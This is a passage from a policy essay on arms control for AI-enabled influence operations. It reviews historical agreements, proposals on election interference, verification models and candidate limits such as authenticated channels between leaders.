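The UN talks have made more progress on protecting computer systems than on restricting content. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended 11 voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but none forbids propaganda. In 2018 and 2020 Russia and the United States sponsored competing resolutions. In *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021), the Russian contributor found that the countries that sided with Russia were less technologically advanced and tended to favour strong government control of the internet.

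All UN members agreed on a report in March 2021. According to a United Nations summary of the discussions, some participants drew attention to the 2015 code, but the proposal went no further. Two months later a smaller group of experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, expressed concern about states' covert information campaigns and said these could lead to escalation. The group added no new rule on such campaigns.

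A working group open to all members continued the talks until 2025. Boyko (2021) counts the creation of this group as an important Russian contribution. In July 2025 the members agreed to replace the group with a permanent body, which was to begin work in 2026 with the existing voluntary norms as its starting point. States in these talks now recognise influence as a threat, but they have not promised to limit it.

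### Russia's offers of mutual non-interference

According to Saradzhyan, Russia also reportedly made two early offers directly to the Trump administration, based on the letters of 1933, and Washington rejected both. He suggests possible reasons, including Moscow's record of breaking such promises, the difficulty of proving who is behind an operation, and a fear of seeming to abandon support for democracy abroad.

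On 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before the American presidential election, President Putin publicly proposed a regular dialogue with the United States, permanent channels of communication and an agreement on preventing incidents in the "information space", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. He also proposed that the two governments exchange guarantees not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, including elections. He invited all countries to promise not to strike first with information technology.

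In October a senior US Justice Department official dismissed the offer as dishonest propaganda while announcing charges against six Russian military intelligence officers for hacking. The offer included no way to verify compliance, so the United States would have had to rely on Russia's word about operations that Russia denied had ever happened. But the channels and the agreement on incidents did not depend on that promise, and the United States could have explored them separately.

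The table compares what these attempts contained for each purpose of arms control.

| Attempt | Make war less likely | Limit the damage of war | Reduce cost and political strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of 1933 | A promise not to encourage armed intervention | Nothing | The main aim; helped to open relations |
| Convention of 1936 | Bans on inciting war; checked news in a crisis | Nothing specific | Correction of false statements |
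| Talks of 1987–90 | Embassy alerts that might catch a dangerous story | Nothing | Fewer hostile stories for about two years |
| UN codes of 2011 and 2015 | A general promise to keep the peace | Nothing specific | Less foreign interference, at the price of more censorship |
| Offer of 2020 | Channels and rules for handling incidents | Nothing specific | Guarantees against interference in elections |

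All five dealt mainly with peacetime. Only the 1936 convention specifically required its members to get the facts right in a crisis, and the states most likely to start a war did not join it.

### Narrower proposals

American writers have since looked for rules that would stop secret interference without restricting open speech. In *Banning Covert Foreign Election Interference*, Knake (2020) proposes that the United States act first. The president would forbid the intelligence agencies to interfere secretly in foreign elections, and Congress would refuse to fund such interference. Other democracies would then make the same promise and punish states that kept interfering, and negotiations with Russia would follow.

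Knake's model is an American promise not to steal trade secrets to benefit its companies, which led to a similar agreement with China in 2015. By his account, that agreement held until trade relations broke down under Trump. The precedent is less encouraging because the United States was also threatening sanctions at the time.

One objection is that the United States has itself interfered in many elections. Knake cites the political scientist Dov Levin, who found at least 81 cases between 1946 and 2000, 53 of them covert. Seventeen of the covert cases happened while the United States belonged to the Organization of American States, whose charter forbids intervention.

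Knake replies that the secret operations achieved little. Levin estimates that open support raised a candidate's share of the vote by 5.4 per cent on average and covert support by 2.2 per cent. Moving 2.2 per cent of voters from one candidate to the other changes the gap by 4.4 points, so covert help could normally decide only a close contest. The American-backed candidate won by less than 5 points in just four of the 53 covert cases. The United States would therefore give up a weak tool, and it has more to lose than most countries if everyone uses it.

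He also argues that there is little evidence of recent covert American interference, and notes that the documents Edward Snowden leaked revealed none. That absence is weak evidence, because most of the documents came from an agency that intercepts communications and does not run political operations. Knake's rule would also cover only elections, so it would not have prevented the American military from using false accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines, as Reuters reported in 2024.

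Critics also say that a president can cancel his own order at any time, which is why Knake wants Congress to act too. He concedes that the wording would need care. An American order banning assassination has been in force since the 1970s, but it does not define the word, and government lawyers have interpreted the ban so narrowly that it has not stopped the targeted killing of terrorist leaders.

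Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former intelligence official, suggested a looser arrangement in The Strategist's *Rules of the cyber road for America and Russia* (2019). He thought a conventional treaty would not work because the difference between a weapon and an ordinary program may be one line of code or the user's intention. Instead, the United States and Russia would each announce what they would not do in the other's politics and set up a regular process for raising complaints. Russia could still broadcast its views openly through its television network RT, but it could not run false accounts or release hacked emails. Groups acting for a state would have to say so.

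This is close to Schelling's tacit restraint, except that each side writes down its own limits. The announcements need not match, and neither government has to admit past offences, though Nye favoured an American admission. The consultations are essential, because each side would interpret its own promises generously and the other's strictly.

Sceptics answered that Russian and American values differ too much for an agreement to work. Nye replied that the differences were greater during the Cold War, yet the two countries still agreed on ways to avoid accidents. The sceptics also said that Russia had no reason to accept, because its own elections are not competitive. Nye thought retaliation could supply a reason, for example a threat to reveal or freeze foreign leaders' hidden wealth. That might work, but it would itself be a form of interference, and Moscow might respond in kind before agreeing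 to anything. Nye expected only a reduction in Russian interference.

Saradzhyan's proposed pact would bind only governments and those they pay. It would ban them from publishing stolen material to sway a campaign and from hacking the vote count, but would not restrict newspapers or private organisations. He advises against making it a treaty because he thinks Congress would reject one. In Zabierek and colleagues, the American contributors favour a narrower agreement on ballots and voting machines, which they expect to be easiest for both sides to accept. Those rules would protect the count but would not limit persuasion, the part of election interference that AI changes most.

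Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about general agreements in *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace*, a RAND study of norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave. They found a very wide gap between the United States and both Russia and China, and little room for mutual restraint. But they found that a norm can affect governments whose leaders disagree with it, and that private groups can help to establish one. Simple norms that appeal to emotion tend to work better than complicated, dry ones.

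Under one proposal, the United States would first bring its own conduct into line, build support among its allies and impose costs on violators, while seeking informal promises from Moscow and Beijing. The proposal would prohibit direct interference in elections, among other things. Most of the arguments since 1933 have been about whether a government was behind the interference, and a simpler rule such as "Do not secretly interfere in elections" would not resolve that question.

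## Which limits on AI-enabled influence could be defined, checked and kept

States have kept some arms control agreements through decades of hostility and broken others within a few years. Lamberth and Scharre, who studied past agreements for lessons about AI, attribute the difference to how much states want a limit and how well they can keep it.

### What makes a limit worth having and possible to keep

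States want to limit a weapon when its horror or disruptiveness outweighs its military value. A weapon may be horrible because it causes needless suffering or kills indiscriminately, and disruptive because it upsets the balance between states or threatens a ruler's hold on power. Lamberth and Scharre count the medieval popes' bans on the crossbow as limits on a disruptive weapon. Most states have given up gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which are far more horrible but also much more useful to them.

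AI-enabled influence is certainly disruptive, since governments fear foreign messages that might turn their people or officers against them. Its value is less certain. The measured effects on mass opinion are small, which should make influence easier to give up, but a government that believes its own secret tools work won't find them easier to give up. Value is also easier to judge in hindsight, since after a ban has held for 50 years it is easy to say that the weapon was never much use.

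Whether states can keep a limit depends on how clear the rule is, whether they can comply with it, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them have to agree. The ban on gas before the First World War failed partly because it was unclear. It covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany was technically within the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A ban on faked videos would similarly fail to cover faked telephone calls. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by forbidding any laser designed to blind people, whatever its power, and it has held so far. A rule on influence could likewise forbid an act, such as imitating a foreign leader, whatever software the forger uses.

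Unwritten limits also have to be obvious in Schelling's sense, which means they must mark a difference in kind rather than degree. He noticed that the unspoken understandings between Washington and Moscow mostly covered what each side did with its weapons, and seldom what it owned. A ban on imitating foreign leaders meets this standard, but a limit of 1,000 false accounts does not, because neither side could see the other's total and each would count differently. A permanent ban on imitation is also better than one that applies only in a crisis, because the two sides may disagree about when the crisis began.

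Lamberth and Scharre similarly found that, in wartime, states have generally kept complete written bans better than written rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The detailed missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are an exception, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

Whether a limit was legally binding has made little difference to whether states kept it. States used gas in the First World War despite a binding treaty, while the two superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. States that held back usually did so because they feared the other side would respond in kind, as Morrow also found for the laws of war.

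### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse to let a rival's inspectors check their compliance. An inspection that proves a base holds no banned missiles may also show the rival how to attack the base. A workable agreement therefore has to make cheating visible enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

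In their model, one state could arm in secret and a rival tries to detect it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can lose if the agreement collapses, G is how much better off it would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt.

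Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The right side is 9 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so the rival has to detect at least 39 per cent of attempts. If its own satellites and spies can do that, the two states can have an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise, the state has to let inspectors in, and if any inspection thorough enough to reach 39 per cent would expose too many secrets, no agreement is possible.

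In the model, everybody learns of a successful attempt, but in an influence operation a successful deception may never come to light. If a state is punished only when its attempt is detected, the left side falls to 20τ. If the attempt also costs almost nothing, the rival has to detect half of all attempts. But if the operation would gain only 20 instead of 100, detecting one attempt in ten is enough. States can therefore manage with poor verification if the rule forbids something that is not very useful.

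Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in several negotiations. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use them to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The limits on battleships avoided the problem because spies could find out what each country was building.

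AI-enabled influence is hard to inspect without exposing secrets. To confirm that an intelligence service runs no false accounts abroad, an inspector would have to look at its targets and methods, and perhaps the names of its agents, which no service would allow. At an AI company, an inspector checking whether engineers had trained a model to persuade people might see the model itself, the training data and work for military customers. The findings would also go out of date quickly. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state can change its software after the inspectors leave, far faster than it can build another missile.

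Agreements on influence would therefore have to be what Coe and Vaynman call closed deals, which each side checks with its own intelligence and public information. But a government that publishes proof of a breach may reveal how it found out and lose the source.

### How states have checked their agreements

Nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala to sort the agreements into four levels of oversight, and those with none form the largest group. At the top level, an independent body verifies what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification,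 and the 2000s produced none.

Wan and colleagues conclude that nothing slows the collapse of agreements without enforcement once trust declines. Their count doesn't establish this, because it records what the agreements provided for, not whether states kept them. Lamberth and Scharre regard the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as fairly successful, though neither requires formal inspections. The figure of 40 per cent is mildly encouraging for limits on AI-enabled influence, since it means that states often accept limits without inspectors. The shortage of new inspection agreements since the 1990s is discouraging for any plan to put inspectors into AI laboratories, because governments have lately been unwilling to accept them even for missiles.

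Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, published in *War on the Rocks*, that AI may also make the problems of verification worsen one another. Daley begins with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspection.

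Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every AI training run above a certain size. To check compliance, monitors would want records of chips, electricity and network traffic. These records could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power or how a company trains its best models. AI is making such inferences easier, even from records stored years earlier. The inspected side therefore releases less, and doubts about its compliance grow. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying.

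Daley suggests "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment would report only whether the inspected side was complying, and that side could confirm what the equipment had collected. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state, but still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring because they are visible industrial events. There is no such event to watch for with persuasion, since even a model small enough to run on a laptop can be persuasive.

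### Six candidate limits

The limits in the table range from a secure line between leaders to a cap on what AI models can do.

| Limit | Purpose | How a breach would be seen | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation of leaders or commanders in a crisis | Make war less likely; protect orders to stop fighting | The person imitated knows at once; the maker is hard to trace | Rival nuclear powers first, then other states in dispute |
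| No influence aimed at nuclear command and warning staff | Make war less likely | Staff report an approach, or their own security service finds it | The nuclear powers, starting with the United States, Russia and China |
| Authenticated channels between leaders | Make war less likely; help to end one | A message fails its check, or nobody answers | Each pair of rivals |
| Consultation when a state finds an operation | Make war less likely; reduce political strain | The other government refuses to meet or to answer | Each pair of rivals |
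| No covert election interference | Reduce political strain | Investigations, leaks and company records, often after the vote | All the states that interfere most |
| Limits on building highly persuasive models | Reduce the cost and strain of a race | Outsiders can test public models but not secret ones | Every state whose companies or agencies can train or adapt a model |

Authenticated channels are the strongest candidate because neither side has to trust or inspect the other. The two governments exchange keys in peacetime, preferably in person. When a leader sends a message, a machine computes a signature from the message's exact words and a secret key, and a machine at the other end checks it. If anybody forges the message or changes a word, the check fails, however well the forger imitates the leader's voice.

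Such a channel is useful even if the other side cheats on everything else, and it doesn't have to expose secrets. On the original hotline, Washington and Moscow encoded messages with random key tapes they delivered to each other, so neither had to reveal its best codes.

A signature proves who sent a message through the channel, but not that the message is true. Russia's false "dirty bomb" warnings of 2022 would have passed every check. A channel also would not stop a forgery that reaches the public first, although the leader it imitates could use the channel to disown it quickly to the other government.

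States could also promise not to aim influence at nuclear command and warning staff. They would agree not to deceive the people who watch for an attack, or persuade the people who would carry out a launch order to disobey it. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, proposes a similar promise about cyber operations against nuclear command systems. Péczeli accepts that this would be hard to verify and relies instead on the threat of a response in kind.

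This promise meets most of the conditions. It covers a distinct group of people and needs the consent of only a few governments. A breach could start a nuclear war. The likely benefit is small, because a tool for turning submarine captains would have to work on nearly all of them. No armed force is known to depend on such a tool, and Lamberth and Scharre think states find it easier to ban weapons before their forces rely on them. Few private citizens know who these officers are or how to reach them, so a government would be less likely to mistake an amateur's prank for an enemy operation.

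Spying makes the promise harder to define. Intelligence services try to recruit officers who know nuclear secrets, and they won't stop. The promise would have to allow recruitment and forbid only false warnings and incitement to disobey, though an officer who receives a friendly message may not know whether the sender's purpose is allowed or forbidden. A government that discovers a breach may also keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness.

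The cyber-nuclear wargame gives a more serious reason for doubt. In the severe scenario, most teams with secret access to the enemy's command system used it. A leader who expects a nuclear attack might break a promise about influence just as readily. The promise would do most of its good before a crisis, by discouraging intelligence services from building influence tools and testing them on real officers.

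The ban on imitating leaders is almost as strong. It is simple, and the victim always knows that the recording is false. But anybody with a laptop can make one, so the victim can't easily tell whether the culprit is a hostile government, a criminal or a prankster, and can't respond in kind without knowing who did it. In wartime, the ban would also prohibit forged orders, a lawful ruse that armies may want to keep. A narrower wartime rule against forging orders to surrender or cease fire would have a better chance.

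Consultation of the kind American and Soviet officials discussed in 1988 would require little of governments. It can't stop an operation, and a government may use the meeting to deny everything. Still, a quick answer might limit the spread of a dangerous story, and regular meetings would give governments somewhere to complain about breaches of the other rules. Péczeli notes that informal measures like this are quick to negotiate and need no ratification, but are easy to abandon.

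The weakest candidate is a limit on building highly persuasive models. Persuasiveness is a matter of degree, so any threshold would be arbitrary, and a model's score would change with the topic and the people in the test. The same ability is also useful for selling insurance and helping doctors persuade patients to take their medicine. Checking secret models would require inspections that intelligence services and companies can't accept.

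A great many states would also have to agree to such a limit, and it would not hold for long. Lamberth and Scharre report that a freely available equivalent of the language model GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet. They favour controlling the chips that companies need to train the largest models, but persuasion doesn't require the largest models. One option in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. Outsiders could test whether a public chatbot followed such a rule, but they couldn't test a government's private copy.

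A ban on covert election interference is weak because states would keep arguing about who was responsible for each operation. Proof often arrives after the vote, and publishing it can expose an intelligence source. States could still accept the ban, since they would be giving up only a modest tool.

The bargain is also lopsided, because Russia and China have no competitive elections to protect. Schelling thought that combining several measures in one agreement could offset such imbalances. Washington might promise to stop secretly supporting opposition movements in Russia or China, but Congress would probably object. *Demonstrating Restraint* also expresses doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Moscow and Beijing presumably share that doubt.

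### The case against any agreement

Some critics would reject all six. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat. American courts and officials would enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would have its own organisations ignore them. The victors of the First World War knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

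The objection that China would cheat is strongest where cheating could bring a lasting lead, as with a cap on AI training. It is much weaker against an authenticated channel, which gives China nothing to cheat on. If Beijing broke a promise about nuclear staff, the United States would have given up only a tool that would probably fail, and it could withdraw its own promise. This answer depends on the breach being discovered and someone responding to it. Critics have good historical grounds for doubting that anyone would respond, so the governments should agree in advance on what will follow a breach.

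Dodge and Hochberg also object that AI is a general industrial capability, not a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model "can write a legal brief in the morning", draft a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, with no visible change in anyone's stock of arms. Vaynman and Volpe study this difficulty across many technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). In Daley's summary, missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents. It is even harder to tell what a persuasive chatbot is being used for.

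This objection is close to decisive against limits on building persuasive models, but it has little bearing on rules about how governments use them. A promise not to forge a president's voice, for example, doesn't require anyone to count models. Lamberth and Scharre point out that industrial states limited particular uses of technology, such as submarine attacks on merchant ships and gas warfare, with mixed results, but never tried to ban chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

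As an alternative, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent. This would do little to limit AI-enabled influence, because a government can run a persuasive model on ordinary equipment. Dodge and Hochberg also concede that the present controls have gaps, citing a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

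The historical record gives the critics more support. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, finds that states have made binding treaties about many destructive technologies, but at best informal arrangements about information technologies. Dumbacher's comparison omits one exception, the 1936 broadcasting convention, but it offers little encouragement because the most aggressive broadcasters did not join.

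Criminals, activists and companies would also remain outside any agreement between governments. States can promise to restrain groups on their own territory, as Moscow did in 1933, but such promises are easy to evade, and a weak government may be unable to keep them. The critics are right that a treaty would remove only some of the forgeries aimed at the general public. But an authenticated channel helps no matter who made the forgery, and a private group would find it hard to deceive another country's missile officers for long.

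### The talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human control. The chair said that the 128 participating states would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement did not settle whether the rules would be binding (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a text (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

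Autonomous weapons should be easier to regulate than AI-enabled influence, because armed forces own most of them and an attack leaves wreckage that investigators can examine. If states needed more than a decade of talks just to agree to start drafting rules on these weapons, a general convention on influence would probably take longer.

Wan and colleagues suggest bypassing the consensus rule, as the campaign against cluster munitions did from 2007. The states in that campaign agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included private organisations. The convention was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China. A convention on influence without those three would have the same defect as the broadcasting convention.

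The measures with the best prospects don't need a large conference. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control between adversaries. If such a moment came, the United States, Russia and China could set up authenticated channels or exchange promises about nuclear staff without asking the other 125 states in Geneva.
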